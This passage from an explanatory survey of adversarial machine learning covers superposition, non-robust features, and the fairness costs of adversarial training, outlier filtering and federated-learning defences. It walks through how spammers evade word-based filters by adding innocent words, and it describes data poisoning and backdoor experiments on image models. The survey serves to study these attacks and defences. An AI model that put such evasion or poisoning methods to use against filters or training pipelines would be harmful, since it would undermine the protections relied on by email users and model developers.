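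The ResNet18 evidence is the weakest of the experimental results, because adversarial training changes many things about a network at once. Gorton and Lewis say they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the autoencoder's error. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) reply that nobody has tested for other factors that might affect this measure, which limits what it can show about overlapping features. Gorton and Lewis also acknowledge that they could not change superposition directly in a real network to see whether its robustness changed.

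### A measurement that disagrees

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction with a different measure. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they counted "effective features" instead of measuring errors. If feature $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the layer's total activity, the count is

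$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Four equally active features give $F = 4$. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons in the layer gives the degree of superposition.

Adversarial training raised this count to as much as twice its original level on tasks with two categories and lowered it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. The direction of the change also depended on network size. Single-layer networks with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even on tasks with ten categories. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training leads networks with spare capacity to add defensive features and networks short of capacity to use fewer features.

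This contradicts the simple version of the hypothesis, because some networks became more robust while superposition increased. It may be compatible with the ResNet18 result, because sorting photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories is demanding for a network of that size, and the rule that Bereska and colleagues propose would also predict a reduction there. However, the two teams measured different quantities, and neither used the other's measure on its own networks.

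### Predicting the attack from the overlap

Stevinson and colleagues avoided autoencoders by studying the final layer of a classifier, where each category has a known direction. They began with an artificial task in which each input contained several pieces of evidence for each category, and the correct answer was the category with the most total evidence. They could therefore recalculate the correct answer after every attack, and they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

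The network had to compress the input into fewer numbers than there were categories. Write $W_e$ for the matrix that does this, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ for the directions of the original category and the attacker's target. For a change of fixed total size, the one that most favours the target over the original is

$$\delta \ \propto\ W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

The evidence for each category changes in proportion to how far that category's stored direction overlaps with $w_t - w_s$. An attack meant to turn category 2 into category 6 may therefore also alter the evidence for categories 1 and 4. Projected gradient descent, which doesn't use this formula, found almost the same attacks. The match was 0.97 for 6 categories in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 categories in 30, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and random changes score 0.

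A network with as many dimensions as categories stored them at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks on it succeeded. Networks trained on the same kind of data could arrange overlapping features differently, and this determined whether attacks transferred between them. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the inputs were independent and each network developed its own arrangement, compared with 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

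The team then trained vision transformers, a widely used type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the final one. In one example, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". To test whether overlap predicted such side effects, the researchers compared the predicted and actual effects on each category other than the original and the target. For CIFAR-10's ten categories, the correlation fell from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten.

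The two-dimensional network was unusual because its accuracy on normal photographs was only 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional network. But networks without a narrow layer could show the same pattern. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a common training setting that keeps a network's parameters small. As this reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

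Another result suggests that superposition in the final layer is not the whole explanation. Shi and colleagues note that the CIFAR-10 transformers had low robustness to attack at every width of the narrow layer. Giving each category its own dimension had stopped the attacks altogether in the toy networks, but in the transformers it removed most of the overlap between categories and still left the networks vulnerable. The remaining weakness might come from overlapping features in earlier layers or from some other cause.

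Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. They point out that an attacker will use whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and that this may be superposition in some networks and something else in others. Shi and colleagues reach a similar view of the evidence as a whole. Controlled experiments link overlapping directions to vulnerability, but nobody has established how common the mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

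### Do fragile patterns help every kind of learner?

Ilyas and colleagues showed that fragile patterns, or non-robust features, help a network classify images, but they tested only supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a different challenge by asking whether the same features help networks that learn without labels.

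They followed the earlier method to make two versions of each training set, one that kept the robust features of a label-trained network and one that kept its non-robust features. They then trained networks on each version in four ways: supervised learning; contrastive learning, in which a network learns to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same picture; masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, in which it restores pictures from added noise. To see what each network had learned, they trained a simple linear classifier on its output and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained the same way on the original pictures.

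The robust features were useful under all four training methods. On CIFAR-10, their lowest score was 0.791, where 1 means as good as the original pictures. The lowest score for the non-robust features was 0.307. Attacks transferred well between three network designs that all learned from labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one training method. They compare them to a backdoor trigger, which also predicts a label without meaning anything.

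The earlier finding that ordinary training on the robust images makes a network resistant to attack was not well supported when Li and colleagues repeated the test with AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks. In one of their supervised tests, accuracy under attack was about 12%, and networks that had learned without labels had almost no resistance. The results depended heavily on routine choices about how to vary the training images, but removing fragile patterns from the data did not reliably make networks robust.

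How much this undermines the original account depends on what "real" means. Li and colleagues count a feature as real only if it is useful under every method of learning, while Ilyas and colleagues required only that it predict the label. A shortcut that works only for networks trained on labels is still a security problem for a spam filter trained on labelled mail. The poor transfer between methods is harder to explain by the data alone, because the networks learned from the same pictures but had different weaknesses.

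### Fragile features as parts of robust ones

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose. These features can seem to respond to quirks of the dataset because adversarial changes look like noise to people.

Researchers trained a network on altered, relabelled photographs, so that it should learn only non-robust features. They then tested it on photographs rebuilt to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the first network should have scored about 10% on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing, but it scored between 21% and 23%.

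The researchers repeated the test with fixed targets in case robust features had leaked into the training set. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 11% and 14%, only slightly better than guessing. On ImageNet photographs in nine categories, accuracy was between 22% and 24%, about twice the 11% expected from guessing. The robust and non-robust features are therefore partly entangled, though the CIFAR-10 evidence is weak once leakage is ruled out.

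Entanglement matters for both attack and defence. Springer and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for a slightly robust network fooled ordinary networks more often than examples made for another ordinary network. The difference was largest when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. For a defender, entanglement means that training may not be able to discard fragile features without also losing useful information. For example, a network that learns to ignore fine texture may lose some of its evidence that a picture shows a dog.

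### What would tell the explanations apart

Several well-known findings fit both main explanations, so they cannot decide between them.

| Finding | Explanation from predictive patterns | Explanation from superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks transfer between networks | The networks learned the same fragile patterns | The networks arranged their features in similar ways |
| Networks learn something true from altered, relabelled images | The alterations contain patterns that predict the new label | The alterations activate overlapping combinations of useful features |
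| Adversarial training lowers accuracy | The network gives up patterns that helped it | The network can store fewer features |

A better test is to keep the data the same and change only how much room the network has to store features. In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, the attacks stopped working when the network had enough room, which an explanation based only on the data would not predict. But the linear classifier in the example of the hundred weak clues has no inner layer in which features could overlap, and an attacker can still defeat it. Each mechanism can therefore cause vulnerability without the other, at least in simple models. Running the same test on a full-sized network would require a way to control its superposition.

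Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability, a network would have to give up some of the capacity that overlapping features provide in order to become robust. Results from Bereska and colleagues suggest that this loss may be smaller for large networks on easy tasks, since those networks became more robust without giving up features.

### Adding innocent words to spam

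Both explanations concern features that a network learned. If learned features were the whole problem, a classifier whose features people had chosen should be much harder to fool. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek tested two filters of this older kind. They had trained the filters on 500,000 emails from before May 2004, which users of Microsoft's Hotmail email service had labelled as spam or legitimate.

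People had decided that the filters would use words and certain properties of the message header as features, just under 290,000 in all, and training set only the features' weights. Each filter added up the weights of the features in an email and blocked it if the total exceeded a threshold. The more common type, called naive Bayes, set each weight by comparing how often a word appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. The other, called maximum entropy, adjusted all the weights together to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible.

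A spammer can defeat such a filter by adding words with negative weights, which count as signs of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek first considered a spammer who cannot test messages on the filter. Adding random dictionary words made an email look more like spam, because spammers were already using them. Common English words worked, but in most cases the spammer would have needed about a thousand or more. The best method was to use public collections of text to choose words that are common in ordinary writing and rare in spam. With the right collection, adding fewer than 150 words got half of the blocked spam past either filter.

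A spammer with an account on the email service can do better by testing messages against the filter. The spammer starts with a legitimate message that the filter accepts and changes it one word at a time into spam until the filter blocks it, which produces a message that only just counts as spam. The spammer then adds each word in a dictionary to this message in turn and keeps the words that get it through. Once this list was refined, 30 words were enough to get half of the blocked spam past either filter.

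With both filters set to block the same share of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter. However, its strongest sign of legitimate mail could by itself provide 63% of what a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. A spammer working without feedback still generally found naive Bayes somewhat easier to beat. In early tests, frequent retraining was an effective defence, especially when the newest messages counted for more.

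### What learning adds

Lowd and Meek's results show that evasion does not depend on learned features. It requires only a change to the input that is easy for the attacker to make and affects the model's answer. Transfer did not begin with neural networks either, because the spammer without feedback was using public text to estimate the weights of a filter they could not see. Poisoning requires training, but not learned features. The 2008 attack that taught a spam filter to block genuine messages also worked on a filter that counted words.

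Choosing features by hand does let engineers consider how much changing each one would hinder an attacker. Lowd and Meek quantify this for each feature in *Adversarial Learning*, a companion work on how attackers can reconstruct a filter's weights. A spammer can easily add an innocent word, but removing the sales pitch defeats the purpose of the email. Likewise, someone who hides malware in a PDF can change the file's title freely but has to keep the code that does the damage. An engineer can build a detector around the features whose change would hinder an attacker most. The Hotmail filters were not built this way, and their hand-chosen features gave them little protection.

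When training finds the features, engineers don't get to weigh these drawbacks. The attacker's changes can also be much harder to notice. Getting past the word filters took 30 or more extra words, while shifting pixel values by 8 on a scale of 255 can change an image classifier's answer without visibly altering the photograph.

Superposition adds a difficulty that the word filters did not have. When features overlap inside a network, an attacker can disturb one by activating others, and repairing one may affect the rest. The word filters gave each word its own weight, so adding "meeting" to an email did not change how much "click" counted. An engineer who found that spammers were abusing a word could set its weight to zero without changing the others.

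## The case that training against attacks costs fairness

A network that stops using fragile features during adversarial training makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs. The argument that security reduces fairness starts from the possibility that these extra mistakes are unevenly distributed. If the network relied on fragile features most for its hardest categories or its smallest groups, accuracy falls most for them.

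### Who needs the fragile features

Suppose a spam filter serves two regions. In region A, legitimate mail looks nothing like advertising, so the filter can recognise it from its content. In region B, many small shops send customers offers that read much like spam, and the filter distinguishes these offers from spam by an invisible formatting character that the shops' software happens to add. A spammer can copy that character, so adversarial training pushes the filter to ignore it. This barely affects senders in region A, but it removes the evidence the filter relied on to deliver the shops' offers in region B.

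The argument rests on two premises. The first is that ordinary training uses fragile features wherever they help, which the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues support. The second is that these features help most where more robust evidence is scarce. It may be scarce because one category closely resembles another, or because the training set has so few examples from a group that the network has had little chance to learn robust features that suit it. The second premise needs separate evidence, which researchers have mostly looked for in categories of photographs.

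### Cats and cars

The early evidence comes from a 2020 experiment in which Xu and colleagues compared the errors of the ordinary and the adversarially trained network in each CIFAR-10 category. The categories all have the same number of photographs, so a shortage of cat pictures could not explain the result.

| Category | Standard error, ordinary training | Standard error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training |
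|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (worst) | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 74.7% |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 47.0% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car (best) | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

(The paper's text gives slightly lower errors for cats, 32.8% and 82.4%.)

Before adversarial training, robust error was 100% in every category. The training lowered it by 65.7 points for cars and raised standard error by 4.3 points. For cats, it lowered robust error by only 17.3 points and raised standard error by 23.5 points.

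Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. On these figures, adversarial training reduces total mistakes on cars once an attacker alters more than about 6% of car photographs. For cats, the share has to exceed about 58%. A developer who expects attacks on one photograph in five should therefore expect the defence to reduce mistakes on cars and increase them on cats.

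How much the gap grows also depends on how one measures it. Adversarial training raised the difference in standard error between cats and cars from 9.5 points to 28.7. The ratio between them hardly changed, because both errors roughly tripled. The network made 6.3 times as many mistakes on cats as on cars before the training and 5.7 times as many afterwards. Xu and colleagues measure differences in points, which is reasonable if each mistake does the same harm, but the claim that adversarial training makes the gap worse depends partly on that choice.

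Difficulty under ordinary training also doesn't fully predict which categories will suffer. The standard errors on deer and horses started within a percentage point of each other, but after training against attacks, the error on deer was more than twice the error on horses.

The problem appears with more than one way of training against attacks. Xu and colleagues found similar patterns with a larger network, a different kind of limit on the attacker's changes, and a set of photographed house numbers, where the digits 3 and 8 had the highest errors on unaltered images after both kinds of training. Randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, also left cats and dogs with the highest errors.

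### Two classes of unequal spread

A larger gap might follow from lower overall accuracy, so Xu and colleagues analysed a simple case in which average accuracy changes little. Two equally common classes each form a bell-shaped cloud of points, one more spread out than the other. The researchers proved that the linear classifier that minimises robust error makes more standard errors on the spread-out class, and fewer on the compact class, than the one that minimises standard error.

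An example in one dimension, with illustrative numbers, shows why. Suppose a classifier gives each photograph a single score. Cats average +2 with a standard deviation of 2, because they vary a lot, and cars average −2 with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier answers "cat" when the score is above a threshold $t$. Writing $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, the standard errors are

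$$R_{\text{cat}} = \Phi\Big(\frac{t-2}{2}\Big), \qquad R_{\text{car}} = \Phi\big(-(t+2)\big)$$

Raising the threshold $t$ slightly makes the classifier get more cats wrong and more cars right. The average error is lowest where these two effects balance, which happens when the curves for cats and cars have the same height at $t$. Here, that is at $t \approx -0.34$.

Now suppose an attacker can shift any score by up to 1. The worst attack moves every cat down by 1 and every car up by 1, so adversarial training has to separate classes with averages of +1 and −1. At the old threshold of −0.34, the curve for the shifted cars is about twice as high as the curve for the shifted cats, so moving the threshold slightly to the right would classify about two more cars correctly for every additional cat it misclassified. Training moves the threshold until the curves are equally high again, at about +0.24.

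| | Cats | Cars | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error, threshold −0.34 | 12% | 5% | 8.5% |
| Standard error, threshold +0.24 | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| Robust error, threshold −0.34 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Robust error, threshold +0.24 | 35% | 11% | 23% |

The average standard error rises by less than two points, while the gap between the classes grows from 7 points to 18. With the ordinary threshold, an attacker succeeds equally often against both classes. Training against the attack lowers average robust error by only about two points, and it does so by making cats easier to attack than before.

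### Adding the fragile features

The example has only one feature, and a change of 1 is too small to reverse its average, so the gap does not come from losing fragile features. The error on cars falls in the example, whereas in CIFAR-10 the error rose in every category. Xu and colleagues address this difference in an appendix by adding many weak features that the attacker can reverse. They argue that adversarial training then raises the standard error of both classes, and raises it more for the spread-out class.

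The same illustration can be extended. Give each photograph 48 further features, each averaging 0.5 in the direction of the correct class, and let all features vary independently, with a standard deviation of 2 for cats and 1 for cars. An attacker who can shift each feature by 1 can turn 0.5 into −0.5, so the most robust classifier ignores all 48. An ordinary classifier combines them with the original feature. The combined score has an average distance from zero of

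$$\sqrt{2^2 + 48 \times 0.5^2} = 4$$

while its spread stays the same as before.

| Classifier | Standard error on cats | Standard error on cars |
|---|---|---|
| All 49 features | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Robust feature only, threshold −0.34 | 12% | 5% |
| Robust feature only, threshold +0.24 | 19% | 1% |

Giving up the fragile features lowers cats by about 12 points and cars by 5 (top row to middle row). Moving the threshold lowers cats by another 7 points and raises cars by nearly 4 (middle row to bottom row), so both steps widen the gap.

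Each fragile feature in this example is equally strong evidence of the right answer for cats and for cars. Cats still lose more accuracy when these features are removed, because their scores vary more, which puts more of them on the wrong side of the threshold. The argument can therefore work without any special link between hard categories and fragile features, as long as hard categories have less evidence to spare.

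### The same weak categories in different networks

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues tested how general these gaps are, using several network designs and six image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They wrote down their main questions and methods before running the full experiments, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results.

They compared the networks' patterns of strong and weak categories on a scale where 1 means identical. Networks of different designs scored above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. Changing the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) or other training settings made almost no difference, with scores above 0.97. The agreement was weaker on handwritten digits, where two simple networks scored 0.64. The patterns of five adversarially trained ImageNet networks were even more alike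 than those of the ordinary networks.

These results suggest that the data largely determine which categories are weak, and that adversarial training mostly changes how far below average they are. Benz and colleagues also dispute Xu and colleagues' view that the differences between categories are negligible after ordinary training. In one of their ordinary networks, accuracy was 83.7% on cats, against an average of 92.9%. After adversarial training, the worst category was around 30 points below average.

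Benz and colleagues attribute low accuracy in some categories mainly to their resemblance to other categories. Their networks were least accurate on cats and dogs, and mistook cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats. In CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs with 100 categories grouped into 20 families, most mistakes were between categories in the same family. For example, networks often confused one kind of person with another, but almost never confused a person with a reptile.

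The weakest category can depend on the disturbance as well as on resemblance. Cats were the weakest under attack, but dogs were the weakest when the researchers added artificial frost or pixelation to the photographs.

### A test of the fragile-feature explanation

Benz and colleagues also tested the role of fragile features directly. Following the method of Ilyas and colleagues, they built one training set with mainly fragile features and another with mainly robust ones, and trained a network on each. If networks needed fragile features to classify the hard categories, the first network should have had a smaller accuracy gap between categories and the second a larger one. Both networks had substantial gaps, and Benz and colleagues conclude that the robustness of the features has little to do with which categories do badly.

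This counts against the argument in its original form, in which networks rely on fragile features especially for hard categories. It counts less against the weaker form, in which hard categories have less evidence to spare. In the example with 49 features, a classifier that used only the 48 fragile ones would also do worse on cats, with an error of 1.4% against 0.6% for cars, so the weaker form predicts a gap in both networks. Springer and colleagues found that the two kinds of feature are partly entangled, so the test also cannot separate them completely.

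Researchers have not agreed on a single cause. In the 2025 review, Cresswell lists three explanations for the wider gaps: how features are distributed across groups, how much the categories differ in difficulty, and biases the network acquired during pretraining. The explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. A developer could collect more distinctive examples if resemblance between categories were the cause, but would need a different starting model if the bias came from pretraining.

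### The price of evening out the errors

If a defence works less well on some categories, the obvious response is to give more weight to mistakes on those categories. In a simple version of this, Benz and colleagues raised the weight of every category with below-average accuracy by 0.05 after each pass through the training data, and lowered the weight of the others by the same amount.

| CIFAR-10 network | Average accuracy before reweighting | Average accuracy after | Worst category's distance below average |
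|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 92.9% | 91.1% | From about 9 points to under 3 |
| Adversarial training, no attack | 78.9% | 75% | From about 30 points to about 10 |
| Adversarial training, under attack | 48.8% | 40.2% | From over 30 points to about 15 |

Evening out the errors lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by less than 2 points, but it lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by almost 4 points without an attack and 8.6 points under attack. That network's accuracy on cats under attack rose by about 7 points. Since its average over ten categories fell by 8.6 points, the other nine must have lost about 10 points each on average, so much of the added equality came from lower accuracy on the strong categories.

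Heavily prioritizing one category lowers overall accuracy even more. In ordinary training, giving cats ten times the normal weight raised accuracy on them by only 0.4 points. Giving them a hundred times the normal weight raised it from 83.7% to 97.0%, but lowered overall accuracy to 60.9%. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) lists later training methods that aim to narrow the gap between categories while giving up less robustness.

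### Stronger defences, wider gaps

A developer who expects stronger attacks can train with a larger perturbation budget. Ma, Wang and Liu measured how this affects the categories in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (2022). They trained three network designs on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255, then attacked them all with the same test budgets. The figures below are accuracies for one design, ResNet50, under a one-step attack of 16/255. The last column gives the standard deviation, converted from the variance they report.

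| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all ten | Standard deviation between categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% | 11 points |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% | 15 points |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% | 20 points |

As the training budget rose, the network resisted the attack better on average but worse on cats and deer. This is a stronger result than an uneven gain, and a developer who looked only at the average would have seen only steady progress.

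The increase was much smaller in Wide ResNet, which has broader layers. Its standard deviation rose from about 15 points to 17. The choice of attack also affects the comparison. Against a 20-step attack of the same size, the ResNet50 trained with the smallest budget classified only 3.3% of images correctly, so accuracy was nearly equal across categories because it was close to zero in almost all of them. With the largest budget, average accuracy rose to 23.9%. The standard deviation rose from about 3 points to 12, but fell from about four fifths of the average to about half. Some of the inequality that Ma and colleagues measured under this attack therefore arose because training protected some categories when previously almost none had been protected.

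Ma and colleagues also prove that, for a linear classifier and two bell-shaped classes, the variance in robust accuracy between classes keeps rising with the training budget, provided the spread of the classes meets a certain condition. Their model allows one class to be more common than the other, so it can also represent a small class.

Suppose 90% of inputs belong to a class that averages +2 and 10% to a class that averages −2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold that makes the fewest errors without an attack is −0.55, which is already closer to the rare class because most inputs belong to the common one. Training against attacks that shift inputs by 1 moves the threshold further, to −1.10.

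| | Common class | Rare class | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error, ordinary training | 0.5% | 7% | 1.2% |
| Standard error, adversarial training | 0.1% | 18% | 1.9% |
| Robust error, ordinary training | 6% | 33% | 9% |
| Robust error, adversarial training | 2% | 54% | 7% |

The two classes are equally spread out, so neither is harder in the earlier sense. The gap comes only from the difference in class size, and the defence widens it. If training counted each example from the rarer class nine times, the threshold would move to zero and the classes would have equal errors, but average robust error would rise from 7% to 16%.

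A rare class differs from a minority among the people a system serves, and data about people do not always show the same effect. In *Fast & Fair* (2024), robust training improved some measures of fairness at certain budgets, though it lowered accuracy.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The gap has persisted in later work on image classifiers. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that cats and deer were the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 categories under standard adversarial training. Their method improved results for both but slightly worsened them for some of the stronger categories.

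*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) is a broader audit of 22 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. Many of the networks date from 2019 to 2021. The audit scored each category by how far a network's confidence in the correct answer exceeded its confidence in the next most likely one, without attacking the network. This margin gives a guaranteed minimum for how much an image must change to alter the answer. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and dogs in the other four. In two of the five ImageNet networks, at least one category scored zero to three decimal places, so the method guaranteed it essentially no protection.

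Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust networks tend to treat categories less equally, because the distance between the highest and lowest category scores grows with the average score. Their other measure points the opposite way. It is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. With $K$ categories, scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ and average score $\bar{s}$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |s_i - s_j|}{2K^2\,\bar{s}}$$

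A value of 0 means all categories have the same score. Doubling every score doubles the distance between the best and worst categories but leaves $G$ unchanged. The two CIFAR-10 networks with the smallest and largest distances show how much this matters.

| | Wu2020 | Augustin2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under RobustBench's attacks | 73.7% | 72.9% |
| Average score | 0.105 | 0.488 |
| Lowest category score | 0.047 (dog) | 0.218 (cat) |
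| Distance between highest and lowest | 0.111 | 0.435 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.194 | 0.142 |

Wu2020 is the fairest of the 17 networks when measured by distance, and Augustin2020 is the least fair. But Augustin2020 is more equal than Wu2020 when measured by the Gini coefficient, and even its weakest category scores higher than Wu2020's strongest. The networks resist actual attacks about equally well, so the large difference in their scores probably reflects their confidence more than their robustness. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees can be loose when a network's confidence is poorly calibrated, meaning it does not match how often the network is right.

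Across the whole audit, networks with higher average scores tended to have lower Gini coefficients. On ImageNet, the coefficient fell from 0.454 for the lowest-scoring network to 0.299 for the highest. More robust networks had larger absolute gaps between categories but smaller gaps relative to their average. Similarly, the CIFAR-10 results of Xu and colleagues look worse in percentage points than as a ratio. The audit confirms that defended networks have persistent weak categories, but it included no ordinarily trained networks, so it cannot show how much adversarial training added to the problem.

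All of these measurements come from image classifiers with a fixed list of categories. A language model that writes free text has no such list, so a comparable test would have to measure something else, such as whether safety training protects users equally well in different languages.

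## The case that cleaning data and protecting privacy cost fairness

Like adversarial training, outlier removal and differential privacy can reduce fairness. Outlier removal defends against poisoning, and differential privacy defends against membership inference. Both limit the influence of unusual records, and people from small groups often have unusual records because the developer collected few others like theirs.

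### How a filter picks out suspicious records

A poisoned record usually has to differ from ordinary data to change what a model learns. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) gives this as the reason for removing outliers. If the developer deletes every record that looks too different, the attacker can only add records that do little harm.

The simplest filter calculates the average record of each class, called the centroid, and measures how far each record is from it. If $\mu_y$ is the centroid of class $y$ and $\tau$ is a cut-off that the developer chooses, the filter deletes a record $x$ when

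$$\|x - \mu_y\|_2 > \tau$$

Another filter measures distance only along the line that joins the centroids of the two classes. A third trains a model on all the data and deletes the records that the model fits badly. A record may be distant or fit badly because it is part of an attack, but it may equally come from a group the training set barely covers.

Suppose a class has 10,000 honest records, 500 of them from a minority, and each record has a single score. Scores average 0 in the majority and 1.9 in the minority, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The centroid is 0.095, close to the majority's average, because the majority supplies 95% of the records. A filter that deletes every record more than 2.33 from the centroid has the following effect.

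| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Records before filtering | 9,500 | 500 |
| Share deleted | 2% | 30% |
| Records deleted | 190 | 150 |
| Records after filtering | 9,310 | 350 |
| Share of the data before | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| Share of the data after | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The minority records the filter deletes are the ones least like the majority's, so the average score of those left for training falls from 1.9 to about 1.4.

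If an attacker planted a few records averaging 4, this filter would catch about 94% of them. If the planted records averaged 1.9, it would catch only 30%, the same share of minority records it would delete. A stricter cut-off would catch more of these planted records, but it would delete minority records at the same rate.

### Measuring the loss

In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with EPIc, a filter that repeatedly deletes examples during training if their gradients are unlike any others. An example's gradient shows how it would change the model's parameters. One test used CelebA, a collection of face photographs, to train a model to recognise blond hair. Blond men made up 0.9% of the images, and the researchers poisoned another 1% to add a backdoor.

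EPIc eventually deleted almost all the poisoned images, but it deleted images from the smallest group at a similar rate. To isolate the effect of losing that group, the researchers compared the ordinary filter with two modified versions, one that could not delete the group and one that had to delete it as early as possible.

| Treatment of the smallest group in CelebA | Accuracy on the worst-served group | Overall accuracy | Success of the backdoor |
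|---|---|---|---|
| Filter never deletes it | 54.8% | 93.9% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary filter | 40.5% | 94.0% | 0.1% |
| Filter deletes it early | 34.8% | 93.7% | 0.0% |

The ordinary filter lowered accuracy on the worst-served group by 14 points without lowering overall accuracy. The security gain came from deleting the poison. Deleting the group's examples as well added almost no security, since the backdoor failed in all three cases. However, keeping those examples required group labels, which EPIc does not use.

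The losses were smaller on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the rarest combination is a waterbird on a land background. Under three different attacks, the ordinary filter lowered accuracy on the worst-served group by 3 to 7 points. Each figure averages three runs that often differed by several points, so the evidence from Waterbirds is weaker. The groups in both datasets are combinations of a label and another attribute, such as blond hair and being male, so the results show what happens to rare examples. A social minority will lose accuracy in the same way only if its records are rare or hard to learn.

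Collecting more data may not reduce the bias. Duddu and colleagues describe earlier findings that the bias grew as the training set grew, because the filter classified more minority records as outliers.

It may be better to check the effect of each deletion before making it final. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proposes a filter that selects sets of suspicious records within each combination of label and group. The filter retrains the model without each set and tests accuracy and fairness on clean data, so the developer can keep records whose removal would harm a group. This requires clean data with group labels. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest giving filters a small, trusted set of examples in which every group is well represented, though they warn that collecting one may be difficult.

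### Unusual participants in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train one model without sending their data to a central server. Each device trains on its own data and sends the server an update, a list of proposed changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates and sends back the new model. A malicious device can send any update, so the server often filters updates much as a developer filters records.

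Suppose ten phones each send a suggested change to one parameter of a speech recogniser. Seven phones send 0.1, two that belong to speakers of a rare dialect send 0.9, and an attacker's phone sends 5. Without the attacker's value, the average is 0.28.

| How the server combines the proposals | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 0.75 |
| Average after dropping the two highest and two lowest | 0.23 |
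| Median | 0.10 |

Taking the average lets the attacker choose the result. Using the median instead removes the attacker's influence, but it also gives the same result as if the two dialect speakers had never taken part.

*Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), a survey, warns that filters based on distance assume all participants have similar data, which makes them unsuitable when participants differ. The same assumption can let attackers through. *Fairis* (2026) points out that an attacker can design updates that keep the model's accuracy close to normal and worsen only its treatment of groups. These updates are ordinary enough to pass a distance filter, which may reject updates from an honest but unusual device.

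The conflict is sharper when the server tries to help the devices that the model serves worst. In a method called q-fair federated learning, each device multiplies its update by a power of its loss:

$$u_i = F_i^{\,q}\,\Delta_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the device's ordinary update, $F_i$ is its loss, and $q$ sets how much a high loss increases the device's influence. With $q = 1$, a device with a loss of 2 sends an update twice as long as its ordinary one. An attacker can also send a long update, and the server cannot distinguish the two by length alone.

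*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often filters confuse malicious updates with honest ones that have high losses. In each round of training, ten honest devices and four malicious ones sent updates. The paper recorded the share of malicious updates that each filter rejected, and the share it rejected of the honest updates with the highest losses (the top fifth). H-nobs filters updates by length. BOBA checks whether an update looks like a plausible mixture of the categories in the data, but does not account for the fairness weighting. FUSE is the paper's own method.

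| Filter | Highest-loss honest updates rejected, photographs (CIFAR-10) | Malicious updates rejected, photographs | Highest-loss honest updates rejected, news articles | Malicious updates rejected, news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-nobs | 35.0% | 63.3% | 22.2% | 68.6% |
| BOBA | 0.3% | 27.1% | 0.0% | 29.7% |
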